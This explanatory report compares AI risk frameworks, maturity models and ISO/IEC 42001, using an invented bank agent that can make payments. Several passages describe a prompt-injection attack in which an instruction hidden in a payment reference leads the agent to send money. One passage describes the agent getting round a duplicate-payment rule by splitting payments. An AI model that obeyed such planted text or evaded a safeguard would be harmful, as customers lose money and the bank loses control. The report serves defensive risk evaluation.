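# How risk-management frameworks and maturity models organise AI safety evaluation

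## Safety evaluation, risk frameworks and maturity models: the basic ideas

Safety evaluation is any test or measurement that gathers evidence on whether an AI system could cause harm. Organisations that build or buy AI systems usually use risk-management frameworks and maturity models to decide how much evaluation to do. Risk-management frameworks set out what an organisation should do to identify, measure and treat risks. Maturity models grade how developed an organisation's practices are, from ad hoc to systematic and adaptive. Both come from older fields such as manufacturing, software contracting and cybersecurity.

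The example here is an invented customer-service agent on a bank's website. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on a great deal of it. The bank rents this model from an outside developer. The agent answers questions about accounts and, once a customer has logged in, can move up to £500 at a time from that customer's account to any other. A wrong answer about opening hours would be a nuisance, but if the agent sends £500 to a stranger, the bank may never recover it.

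### Three ways to look for harm

Stress testing means testing a system under extreme, adverse or unfamiliar conditions, including beyond its known limits. The bank's engineers might slow the payment system so that confirmations arrive late. The agent sees no confirmation and sends the payment again, so the customer pays twice. The engineers might also pose as the executor of a dead customer's estate, a case the bank never designed the agent for. They would then see whether it hands over to staff or improvises a transfer.

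In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, whereas a stress test involves no attacker. A red teamer at the bank might send a test customer one penny, with an instruction in the payment's reference field to forward £500 to the red teamer's account. When the customer later asks the agent to summarise recent payments, the agent reads the reference and may treat it as an order. Slowing down the payment system would never expose this flaw, because it appears only when somebody writes such an instruction. However, red teamers try only the attacks they can think of, and finding one way in gives the bank very little information about how often ordinary customers come to harm.

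Production monitoring (also called post-deployment or post-market monitoring) means measuring a system's behaviour and effects while it is in real use. Suppose that two months after launch, a gang starts phoning elderly customers and coaching them, line by line, through a chat with the agent. The customers request each transfer themselves, and each looks normal on its own. The bank can see the trouble only in the totals, as transfers to newly opened accounts increase, followed by disputes. The engineers could not have tested for this scam before release because it did not yet exist. But the bank learns of the problem only after customers have lost money, and only if it counts disputes over the agent's transfers.

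Another reason to keep measuring after release is that pre-release tests can miss rare errors. If the bank runs 3,000 test conversations and sees no wrong transfer, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 (by the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of trials). At 20,000 conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 20 wrong transfers daily. The calculation also holds only if the test conversations resemble the real ones, and the bank doesn't know before launch whether they do. In its voluntary guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the same warning about laboratory measurements and advises testing both before deployment and regularly during operation.

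### What a test checks, and against what

NIST calls all this checking test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification and validation are easy to confuse. NIST uses the definition of validation from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, which is confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The framework does not define verification, but engineers generally use the word to mean checking that a system matches its written specification.

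Suppose the bank's specification requires the agent to ask for confirmation before any transfer above £100. Engineers verify this by running thousands of transfers and counting the confirmations, and the agent passes every time. Validation means checking whether the confirmation step protects customers. It does not protect the customer with a fraudster on the telephone, because she presses "yes" when the caller tells her to, so the specification is wrong even though the agent meets it.

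It also matters whether the bank evaluates the model or the system. The model is the language model alone, while the system also includes the bank's instructions to it, the payment tool, the login check, the £500 limit and the staff who take over difficult cases. NIST places model validation in the development stage and system validation in deployment. The outside developer may truthfully report that its model refuses nearly every request to help with fraud, but the bank learns little from this about the instruction in the reference field, because that attack depends on what the bank lets the model read and do. NIST notes that developers often don't know how others will use their systems, and that a developer's risk metrics may not match those of the organisation deploying the system. The system can also be safer than the model alone. If the payment software enforces the £500 limit, the limit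 holds however badly the model behaves.

After testing, somebody has to decide whether the risk is small enough. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Suppose the agent makes 200,000 transfers a month, testing suggests that 1 in 2,000 would go wrong, and the average loss is £300. The bank then expects 100 bad transfers and £30,000 of losses a month. A one-day delay on payments to new accounts stops three-quarters of the bad transfers, leaving 25 and £7,500 of losses. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk the bank has decided to accept, say £10,000 a month.

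The bank estimates its residual risk but chooses its risk tolerance, so it can bring the risk within the tolerance by adding safeguards or simply by raising the tolerance. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, although the safety item in its framework, MEASURE 2.6, requires that residual risk not exceed it. NIST also notes that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities. In the example, the 25 customers who each lose £300 had no say in setting the £10,000 tolerance.

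### Frameworks, standards, maturity models and laws

People use these four names loosely, but the differences matter in practice for the bank. A framework sets out what to do. Under NIST's, the bank would identify the ways its agent could hurt people, measure those risks, act on the measurements and make named staff responsible for the work. NIST says that the framework is voluntary and that its actions are not a checklist, and it lets users select the parts that suit them. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page on the framework, contrasts it with a prescriptive standard because NIST defines a process and leaves the choice of particular controls to the organisation.

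A certifiable standard sets requirements that an auditor can check one by one. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, under which an outside body can certify an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and review procedures for AI. A maturity model grades how well an organisation does the work. If two banks both practise red teaming, one without a schedule and the other before every release with trained people and a budget, a maturity model gives the second a higher grade. A law makes some of this work compulsory, and a regulator or court can punish an organisation that ignores it.

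These categories overlap. Governments can make voluntary guidance mandatory by ordering its use, and NIST (2024) expects some organisations to adopt its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 for that reason. A law also does not always apply more widely than a voluntary text. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) decided against basing their AI maturity model on the European Union's AI Act, partly because many of its requirements apply only to high-risk systems and other companies could call it irrelevant to them.

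Recent US federal texts use "Super Intelligence" (SI) where older ones use AI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to switch (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI and does not require agencies to rewrite older documents. In December, Giella still found both terms on agencies' websites (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

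### Where maturity models came from

The best-known early maturity model began as a way for the US federal government to assess its software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) traces the model's principles to the statistical quality control that Walter Shewhart promoted in the 1930s, and its form to Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979), which described five stages through which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted Crosby's stages to software, and Humphrey took the idea to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. The institute's first account, *Characterizing the Software Process* (1987), already had five levels. The table gives the 1993 version, and its last column applies each level to the bank.

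| Level | Practice at this level | The bank's testing of its agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Ad hoc work; success depends on individuals | One careful engineer tries to break the agent before launch; after she leaves, nobody does |
| 2. Repeatable | Basic project management; teams can repeat earlier successes on similar projects | The team keeps its test plan and runs it on the next version |
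| 3. Defined | One documented process for the organisation, which each project tailors | Every AI team follows the same procedure and has training in it |
| 4. Managed | Detailed measurement of process and product | The bank sets a target for wrong transfers per million and investigates when the figure leaves its usual range |
| 5. Optimizing | Continuous improvement from data and trials of new methods | Staff trace the cause of each failure and change the tests for all the bank's agents |

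Paulk and colleagues estimate that moving from Level 1 to Level 2 takes several years, and that each later move takes around two. Maturity matters for safety mainly because, as they note, immature organisations often cut reviews and testing first when a project runs late. They also report that too many people mistook the institute's 1987 questionnaire, which was meant as a simple aid for finding weak spots, for the model itself.

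NIST later built something similar for cybersecurity. Its four Tiers (Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive) describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages cyber risk, from informal reactions to continuous improvement. According to NIST's guide to using the Tiers, an organisation in Tier 2 assesses its risks, but not usually in a way that it repeats. NIST (2020) gave the tiers of its Privacy Framework the same four names. NIST's approach differs from the software model in that it encourages a move to a higher Tier when the risks or legal mandates are greater, or when the reduction in risk justifies the cost, so a small firm with little to lose may sensibly stay where it is.

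Sources disagree on whether the Tiers count as a maturity model. A trade book from Packt says they resemble CMMI, the successor to the software model, but that NIST did not intend the framework for grading maturity. Dotan and colleagues nevertheless list NIST's cybersecurity and privacy work among well-known maturity models. They draw on the Tiers in their own scoring of AI practices because NIST's AI framework has no tiers, an omission they find puzzling given what NIST had done elsewhere.

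### Grading a process and grading a result

All these scales grade a process, the way an organisation works. Grading the result would mean measuring the system itself, such as how often it fails a test or how much money customers lose. Paulk and colleagues made this distinction in 1993, using "process capability" for the range of results an organisation can expect from its process and "process performance" for the results it gets. Those results can be better or worse than the process suggests. Level 1 organisations, they wrote, frequently make products that work, though late and over budget. A radical change of technology can leave a project well short of what the organisation's process would predict.

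The bank's agent is a change of that sort. Suppose the bank has tested payment software well for twenty years and is at Level 4. It runs 5,000 test conversations before each release, trained staff review them, and the board sees the figures. None of the 5,000 contains an instruction hidden in a payment reference. An assessor would find complete records and award a high grade, even though a thief could use such an instruction to take money from customers £500 at a time. A rival bank with no testing procedure would get a low grade, but it could not lose money this way if its agent can look up balances but cannot make payments.

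Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not score companies on whether their efforts to reduce harm succeed, and that this leaves room for "ethics washing", where a company looks responsible but goes on doing harm. They argue that ideas such as fairness depend heavily on context, so organisations need freedom to interpret and measure them, and that companies can game direct measures of harm too. The first argument seems weaker for the bank than for a company worried about fairness, because people disagree about what is fair, but hardly anyone would dispute that a double payment is a mistake. Customers will also complain about a double payment whatever the bank has chosen to measure.

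Results are also limited because people have to wait for them. The bank can count double payments within weeks of launch, but it can't count a theft that drains thousands of accounts in one night until it has happened. Anyone judging that risk beforehand has to ask what the bank's red teamers tried and how hard they tried.

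## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write its AI framework, which NIST released in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. Its core is a list of 72 outcomes, each describing in a sentence or two what should be true of an organisation that manages AI risk well. NIST groups and numbers the outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), so MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, is the sixth outcome in the second group under Measure. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome.

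### One risk, from identification to release

Govern covers policies, training and accountability for decisions across the whole organisation. NIST expects most users to start there, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage, though it allows any order once governance is in place. At the bank from the previous section, the board makes the head of payments responsible for deciding whether the customer-service agent goes live. The board also decides how often staff will review the agent after release and what they will do if the rented language model fails.

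Under Map, staff describe the system and its setting and list the ways it could do harm. The bank records what the agent is for, who will use it, the limits of its knowledge and how much loss the bank will tolerate (£10,000 a month). An engineer points out that payment confirmations sometimes arrive late, so the agent might pay twice. MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of each such impact, which the bank can estimate from similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Logs from the bank's phone app show that 1 payment in 200 is confirmed late, so about 1,000 of the agent's 200,000 monthly transfers would be confirmed late. Other wrong transfers account for £7,500 of expected losses, which leaves £2,500 of the monthly limit for double payments. NIST puts a first go/no-go decision at this point, before any testing, and the bank decides to continue.

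The testing happens in the Measure function. The engineers deliberately delay the confirmation in 2,000 test transfers, and the agent pays twice in 120 of them, or 6%. With 1,000 late confirmations a month, the bank should expect 60 double payments. At an average of £300 each, they would cost £18,000, about seven times what the bank has left.

Under Manage, the bank chooses among the four responses NIST names. It could transfer the risk by insuring against double payments, avoid it by taking the payment tool away from the agent, accept it by raising its tolerance, or mitigate it. The bank chooses to mitigate, and changes the payment software to reject a second payment of the same amount to the same account within an hour unless the customer approves it in the app. The engineers run the 2,000 delayed transfers again. This time the agent pays twice in four of them, getting round the rule by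 splitting the repeat payment into two smaller ones. The expected loss falls to £600 a month. At the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate, about 9 in 2,000, the expected loss would still be under £1,400 a month. The head of payments approves the release for this risk, and the bank documents the remaining £600 a month as residual risk.

### MEASURE 2.6 phrase by phrase

The outcome begins with regular evaluation "for safety risks – as identified in the MAP function", though NIST does not specify how often. The reference to Map matters because it ties the safety tests to a list of risks that people drew up earlier. If no engineer had mentioned late confirmations, the bank could have evaluated every risk on its list and still released an agent that paid twice.

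Next, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe before deploying it. NIST takes its definition of safety from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723, under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The bank therefore has to write down the conditions, and its demonstration covers only those. It also needs positive evidence, since NIST warns that failing to measure a risk doesn't make the risk low (or high). Suppose the engineers had repeated only 100 delayed transfers after the fix and seen no double payment. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3%, which means 30 double payments and £9,000 a month. No failures in 100 transfers is much weaker evidence than four failures in 2,000, even though it looks better, and MEASURE 2.6 contains no rule for distinguishing between them.

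The third condition is that residual risk stays within the tolerance. Under MANAGE 1.4, NIST defines negative residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which is why the bank had to count its other wrong transfers before it could judge the double payments. Risks are easy to add when they are all measured in pounds, but harder when one system can both lose money and injure people. NIST concedes that where people cannot agree on the tolerance, a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable. NIST does set one limit itself, which is that development and deployment should stop in a safe manner if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk. It does not define "severe" or "catastrophic", so the user has to decide when that limit applies.

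The system must also be able to fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits. In the case of the executor of the dead customer's estate, the agent fails safely if it moves no money and passes the case to staff. An improvised transfer would be an unsafe failure even if the money reached the right person. Knowledge limits are easier to state for a narrow system, such as one that reads scans from a single type of machine, than for a language model that will try to answer almost anything. NIST acknowledges that the failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict. This gives the bank a reason to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as the £500 limit in the payment software.

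The final element is the metrics, which cover reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times when the system fails. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, while robustness means maintaining that performance when conditions vary. Response time depends on the staff as much as on the software. The agent makes between four and five transfers a minute on average. If a faulty update caused it to send every payment twice and staff took 40 minutes to notice and switch it off, about 185 customers would pay twice. That would cost roughly £55,000, which is more than five months' tolerance. No pre-release test of the older version could have found the fault, because the update introduced it.

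### The Playbook's tests

For MEASURE 2.6, NIST's Playbook chapter *Measure* suggests starting with test data and simulations before any testing in production. It then suggests stress tests under likely strains, such as concept drift and high load, and beyond known limits. NIST also advises consulting people who know the field.

Concept drift means that the right response to the same input changes over time. A transfer to a week-old account may once have been routine, but after gangs start coaching elderly customers, the agent should ask a question about it. The bank's engineers can rewrite some test conversations to match a scam the bank has just seen, and check whether the agent still treats the request as routine. High load can turn a small fault into a large one. Suppose payday brings 20,000 transfers, three times the usual daily number, and slows the payment system so that one confirmation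 in ten arrives late. The bank should then expect four double payments in a day, compared with two in an ordinary month.

NIST also suggests recreating the conditions of past incidents and near-misses, and its references include the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Because the failures are already known, such tests are easy to design but reveal little that is new. Chaos engineering is more open-ended. Engineers break parts of a system to see how the rest responds, as Netflix does with Chaos Monkey, a tool on NIST's reference list that shuts down servers at random. The bank could take a test copy of its service and cut the connection halfway through a transfer or switch off the login check. If the agent still moves money with the login check off, the bank learns that no other component prevents unauthorised transfers.

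The engineers should then document the range of conditions in which they have shown that the system fails safely, and try to widen that range. This is perhaps the most useful suggestion for whoever approves the release. If the engineers record that the agent copes with confirmations up to 30 seconds late, the head of payments can see that nobody has tested a five-minute delay, which a pass mark would not show.

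NIST's remaining suggestions concern live operation. It advises organisations to measure performance in real time, keep statistics on such things as downtime and injuries, continually compare the results with their risk tolerance, and hold timed drills of their incident response. A drill on a Sunday night would show the bank whether 40 minutes is realistic. NIST is still working out what good incident response looks like for AI. In May 2026 it gathered more than 400 people to discuss this, and the resulting report covers gaps in preparedness and response, according to NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The future work listed includes updating NIST's cybersecurity guidelines on incident response and clarifying how responsibilities divide between model developers, deployers and users, which the bank would want settled before an incident involving its rented model.

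Most of these methods come from ordinary software engineering, and they suit faults like the late confirmation, where nobody is trying to deceive the system. NIST says measuring safety often involves "exhaustive testing", which is hardly possible for an agent that accepts any sentence a customer can type.

### Security, monitoring and the other outcomes that bear on safety

NIST deals with attacks under MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience, so a bank that worked through only MEASURE 2.6 could miss a thief who hides an instruction in a payment reference. The suggested actions under MEASURE 2.7 include red teaming, recording the results, and tracking figures such as the time an attacker needs to get past a safeguard. NIST uses "red-team" more loosely than security testers usually do, since its exercises can involve stress conditions without an attacker. It also suggests using these exercises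 to look for mismatches between claimed and actual performance. The bank would therefore attack the whole agent, even though the outside developer has reported good results for the model.

MEASURE 2.5 covers validity and reliability, which matter for safety because the value of a test result depends on the conditions of the test. NIST suggests defining those conditions, reporting the uncertainty (with confidence intervals, for example) and checking whether results hold in other settings. If bank employees typed all the test conversations in careful English, the results may not hold for customers who write in fragments. NIST also advises logging every attempt to use the system outside its validated range, which would give the bank a list of cases like the executor's.

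Under MEASURE 2.4 the organisation monitors the system in production. NIST suggests comparing live figures with those from pre-release tests and setting alerts for anomalies, for instance with control limits, the bounds within which a figure normally varies. The bank expects two double payments a month after its fix. If it sets the alert at seven, chance alone would trigger a false alarm less than once in 200 months. But if the true rate doubled to four a month, the alert would go off in only about one month in nine. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and NIST leaves that trade-off to the user.

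MEASURE 3 covers tracking risks over time, including risks that nobody listed under Map, so it partly fixes the weakness in the first phrase of MEASURE 2.6. For risks that are hard to measure, NIST suggests bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and ways for people to get redress for faulty outputs. MEASURE 3.3 adds channels for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the organisation is supposed to feed these reports into its metrics. At the bank, these reports would include the disputes that coached customers raise.

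MANAGE 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and its retirement. Suggested actions in NIST's Playbook chapter *Manage* include red teaming "at a prescribed cadence", sharing near-misses with other organisations, and decommissioning any system that exceeds the risk tolerance. One action is to test deployed systems for validity and reliability, bias and fairness, privacy, and security and resilience. That list omits safety, which looks like an oversight because MEASURE 2.6 calls for regular safety evaluation.

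Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on it. MANAGE 2.4 therefore covers the means and the authority to bypass or switch off a system. NIST recommends setting thresholds for doing so, investigating the cause afterwards, and setting criteria for putting the system back into service. Under MANAGE 3.2, the organisation also monitors any pre-trained model it builds on. The outside developer might update that model overnight, and the bank's 2,000 delayed transfers would then be evidence about an earlier version of the agent. NIST's report AI 800-4 covers the practical obstacles to monitoring.

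### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A NIST profile applies the framework's outcomes to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), issued in July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Pre-deployment testing is one of its four main concerns, along with governance, content provenance and incident disclosure (NIST, 2024).

The Profile is more critical of existing tests than the original framework is. NIST warns that organisations may test generative systems inadequately, unsystematically or in conditions that don't match real use. Passing a professional licensing exam written for humans does not show that a model is reliable in that profession. Attempts to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions) may not assess its reliability systematically either. Because small changes in the wording of a request can change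 the answer, a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how the system performs in actual use.

To narrow the gap, NIST discusses structured field tests of how people interact with a system and interpret its output, along with red teaming by experts, members of the public or both. It cautions that the value of red teaming depends on the team's background and expertise, and that organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. The suggested actions are also closer to the bank's problems than the Playbook's. They include red teaming for prompt injection (the usual name for attacks like the instruction in the payment reference), regular checks on whether users can get round the safety measures, and the use of minimum performance thresholds, which the bank would still have to choose, as part of the decision to deploy.

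### What NIST leaves to the user

Even an organisation that adopted every suggestion in the Playbook would have four decisions left that largely determine how strict its safety evaluation is.

| Decision | NIST's guidance | What the bank has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Define acceptable limits and compare results with the risk tolerance | How many double payments a month are too many |
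| Frequency | Evaluate "regularly"; choose an interval that suits the system's purpose | Whether to retest monthly, yearly or after each model update |
| Sample size | Report uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals | Whether to run 100 delayed transfers or 2,000, and at what confidence |
| Independence | Involve internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or independent assessors" | Whether anyone outside the bank ever examines the agent |

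The "and/or" in the last row comes from MEASURE 1.3 and means a colleague from another team is enough. NIST goes further in the suggested actions, which recommend separate testing teams and a check on whether the testers have enough independence, standing and resources. It also observes that safety incidents are often related to an organisation's internal dynamics and culture, which seems a good argument for bringing in outsiders. But it says only that independent auditors "may bring important independent perspectives".

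Two banks could therefore both truthfully say that they follow the framework, even if one ran 100 trials without a failure and had a team close to the developers review them, while the other ran 2,000 trials and had an outside laboratory repeat them. The framework has no scale for ranking the two banks. Dotan and colleagues designed their maturity model to fill this gap.

### Why NIST kept it voluntary and general

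NIST wanted one document that organisations of any size could use for any AI technology, in any sector and under any country's laws. It argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on context, so it offers a catalogue of outcomes instead of uniform requirements. Where a sector already has rules on risk, NIST tells organisations to follow them. It also notes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. It lists "pro-innovation" and "resource-efficient" among the qualities it was aiming for.

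The argument from context is convincing for thresholds. No single acceptable failure rate suits both a film recommender and an insulin pump, because a rate loose enough for the recommender would not protect the pump's users. The argument is less convincing for sample size and independence. NIST could have let each organisation set its own tolerance and still asked it to report how many trials supported a safety claim and who ran them. The lack of agreed measurement methods was a better reason for caution on these points, at least in early 2023, when few organisations had much experience of testing general-purpose language models.

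NIST says that using its voluntary framework will not by itself bring about the necessary accountability, culture and incentives, which depend on commitment from senior leaders. In 2023, it presented no evidence that organisations using the framework have safer systems. It left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, and encouraged users to check for themselves whether their risk management had improved.

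### The revision and newer guidance

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but NIST is rewriting it. NIST announces the rewrite on its status page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, but gives no draft, date or version number for the replacement. Under NIST's numbering scheme, only a major revision would become "2.0", so it is too early to use that name. NIST originally planned a formal review by 2028.

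The White House brought forward the revision of the framework. In a notice above the web edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST explains that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) included the task in a March presentation on its part in the plan. The instruction clearly affects GOVERN 3, which concerns workforce diversity, and perhaps MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. MEASURE 2.6, the safety outcome, mentions none of the three subjects, so it could remain unchanged, although NIST may revise more than the plan requires. NIST will update the Playbook only after it has finished revising the framework.

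NIST has started work on a profile for critical infrastructure. It released a concept note on 7 April 2026 and says the profile will point operators towards specific AI risk-management practices. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited on 30 September 2026, still lists the profile as a concept note.

NIST is also writing guidance on particular kinds of evaluation outside the framework. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. An uplift test might compare how far novices get in a dangerous laboratory task with and without the system's help. The bank has little use for such a test, but the developer of the model it rents may well need one.

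## ISO/IEC 42001 and certified management systems

An organisation that wants the outside check that NIST leaves optional can apply for certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and released the first edition in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). Although it has since become a European standard as well, its use remains voluntary. The Slovenian standards body published its edition in May 2026 (SIST, 2026).

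### How the management system works

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, not for how its products behave. ISO 9001 does this for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure and core definitions, so a bank with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can extend its existing committees, audits and records to AI.

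The bank first decides which of its activities the system covers. Top management adopts an AI policy, and the bank sets objectives, which should be measurable "if practicable". One objective might be that the customer-service agent makes no more than five double payments a month. The bank also needs risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO supplies no figures, so the bank could use its tolerance of £10,000 a month. It then assesses each risk against the criteria, considering the consequences for the bank, individuals and society. A separate impact assessment covers the effects on people, including the effects of foreseeable misuse.

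Next the bank selects controls, ISO's term for measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A of the standard contains 38 reference controls, and the bank compares its own list with them to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. The bank then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for each inclusion or exclusion. The bank did not train the language model it rents, so it might exclude the control on preparing data. It would struggle to justify excluding verification and validation, because its risk assessment includes double payments, which it measures by testing. But, as with NIST's Map function, the assessment would give the bank no reason to test for late payment confirmations if nobody there had thought of them.

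Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The bank then audits itself at planned intervals, using auditors chosen for impartiality, and top management reviews the findings. The outside certifier audits the whole management system.

### The controls on testing and monitoring

Under the main testing control, A.6.2.4, the organisation defines and documents its verification and validation measures and specifies criteria for their use. Annex B gives guidance on each control under a matching number, and B.6.2.4 covers acceptable error rates, test data that represent the intended use, the frequency of evaluation, and a plan for evaluating the components and the whole system. The bank might write down before testing that it will accept at most 10 double payments in 2,000 delayed transfers, in which case its repaired agent would pass with four.

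This control's advice to evaluate the system against the documented criteria is only a "should" in Annex B, and an organisation doesn't have to justify departing from it. In practice the bank could hardly skip the tests, because it must implement the controls it selects, monitor whether they work, and ensure that a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. Failing a test does not rule out release, which is a larger gap. If the agent fails, the guidance is to reconsider its intended use, its performance requirements or the way the bank deals with the impacts, so the bank could repair the agent, restrict it or relax the pass mark.

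A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring, with system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support as the minimum. The guidance recommends checking whether the system performs as expected on production data and watching for drift. It also suggests using the performance of non-AI processes as context, so the bank could compare the agent's rate of double payments with that of its telephone staff. The closest the guidance comes to stress testing is a remark that some assessments can require deliberately feeding in erroneous or spurious data. Under A.6.2.8 the organisation keeps event logs at least while the system is in use, and under A.8.3 it gives outsiders a way to report harm.

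Neither annex mentions red teaming. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives three examples of AI-specific attacks: data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), model stealing, and model inversion (recovering training data from a model). The list is open-ended, but it does not include the instruction hidden in a payment reference, so a bank that worked only from the examples would miss that attack.

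The general clauses apply whichever controls the bank selects. Clause 9.1 requires the bank to decide what to measure, when, and by which methods, and the methods must produce valid results. Clause 10.2, which covers corrective action, is more demanding. When the bank fails to meet a requirement, it must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar failures elsewhere, and review whether its remedy worked.

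### From NIST's outcomes to ISO's controls

NIST has published a crosswalk that matches its outcomes, which it calls subcategories, to clauses and controls in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table lists the matches that matter most for safety evaluation, with an assessment of how close each one is.

| NIST subcategory | Matching ISO items | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.4, monitoring in production | Clause 9.1, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 | Close |
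| MEASURE 2.5, validity and reliability | B.6.2.4, B.6.2.5, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 | Fairly close, though ISO has no explicit item on reporting statistical uncertainty |
| MEASURE 2.6, safety | Clause 8.2, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 | Partial |
| MEASURE 2.7, security and resilience | Seven items on policies, roles, data, impacts, objectives and design | Weak: none of the seven is a testing control |
| MANAGE 2.4, switching a system off | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7, B.8.2, B.9.4 | Weak: override and rollback appear mainly as things to document |
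| MANAGE 4.1, monitoring plans after release | Clause 9.2.1, B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.10.4 | Partial: outsiders can report harm, but there is no appeal process |

ISO/IEC 42001 covers part of MEASURE 2.6. Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, which is firmer than NIST's "regularly". The organisation also has to compare risk with its tolerance, through the risk criteria. The standard doesn't require the system to fail safely. Event logs can help the bank detect that the agent is working outside its intended conditions, but logging an improvised transfer from a dead customer's account doesn't stop the transfer. The standard also doesn't address how quickly staff respond to a failure, except in a reference to service levels for user support, so the bank could be certified without ever finding out that it needs 40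 minutes to switch the agent off.

The ISO controls are so broad that the crosswalk is easy to misread. It lists B.6.2.4 against 12 NIST subcategories and B.6.2.6 against 15. Suppose the bank has a good test plan for late confirmations, with pass marks and signed approvals, but has never tested what the agent does when an executor writes in. The plan is reasonable evidence for B.6.2.4, and the ISO controls have no separate line about failing safely for an auditor to check. Anyone who then reads the crosswalk backwards, from the ISO control to MEASURE 2.6, will wrongly conclude that the bank has met NIST's safety outcome. The crosswalk works better as an index for finding ISO records that might contain evidence on a NIST item.

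### The companion standards

Several related documents supply detail that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. An organisation can obtain its certificate without following most of them.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on AI risk management | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on AI impact assessment | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifiers | Published July 2025 |
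| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Final draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Assessing generative AI that turns text prompts into text | In development |

ISO/IEC 23894 explains how to carry out the risk management that 42001 requires, and gives more detail on objectives and sources of risk. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out the required impact assessment. Neither sets a pass mark for a system, but certifiers' audit teams have to know both.

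The 42119 series is closer to the engineers' work. In part 2, ISO (2025) bases testing on risk. The team identifies what could go wrong, ranks each risk by likelihood and consequence, and chooses tests to match. Part 2 adds data-quality testing and model testing to the usual software sequence of testing single units, the connections between them, the whole system, and its acceptance by users. This sequence matters for faults such as double payments, because the model and the payment software may each work correctly alone and fail only when engineers test them together. Part 2 also treats it as essential to repeat the original model tests periodically once a system is in production. A bank that also reran its delayed-transfer tests every month would have a good chance of noticing that an update to the rented model had made the results worse.

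The parts on harder problems are less advanced. Part 3 covers simulation and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. ISO registered its second draft for approval in February 2026 and still offers it as a final draft (ISO, 2026). Part 7 would give the bank a method for red teaming, but it is only an approved work item that began in April 2025, according to the German standards body's project page (DIN, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). Part 8 includes safety and will draw on part 7, and ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft. The bank needs parts 7 and 8 most because its agent takes typed requests and reads text written by strangers.

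### An audit of the bank's agent

ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to make certificates from different certifiers comparable. The standard bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management or doing those clients' internal audits (ISO, 2025). Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection and one year related to AI. Before the audit, the client must declare any confidential material it will withhold, such as source code or raw data, and the audit can't go ahead if the certifier decides it needs that material.

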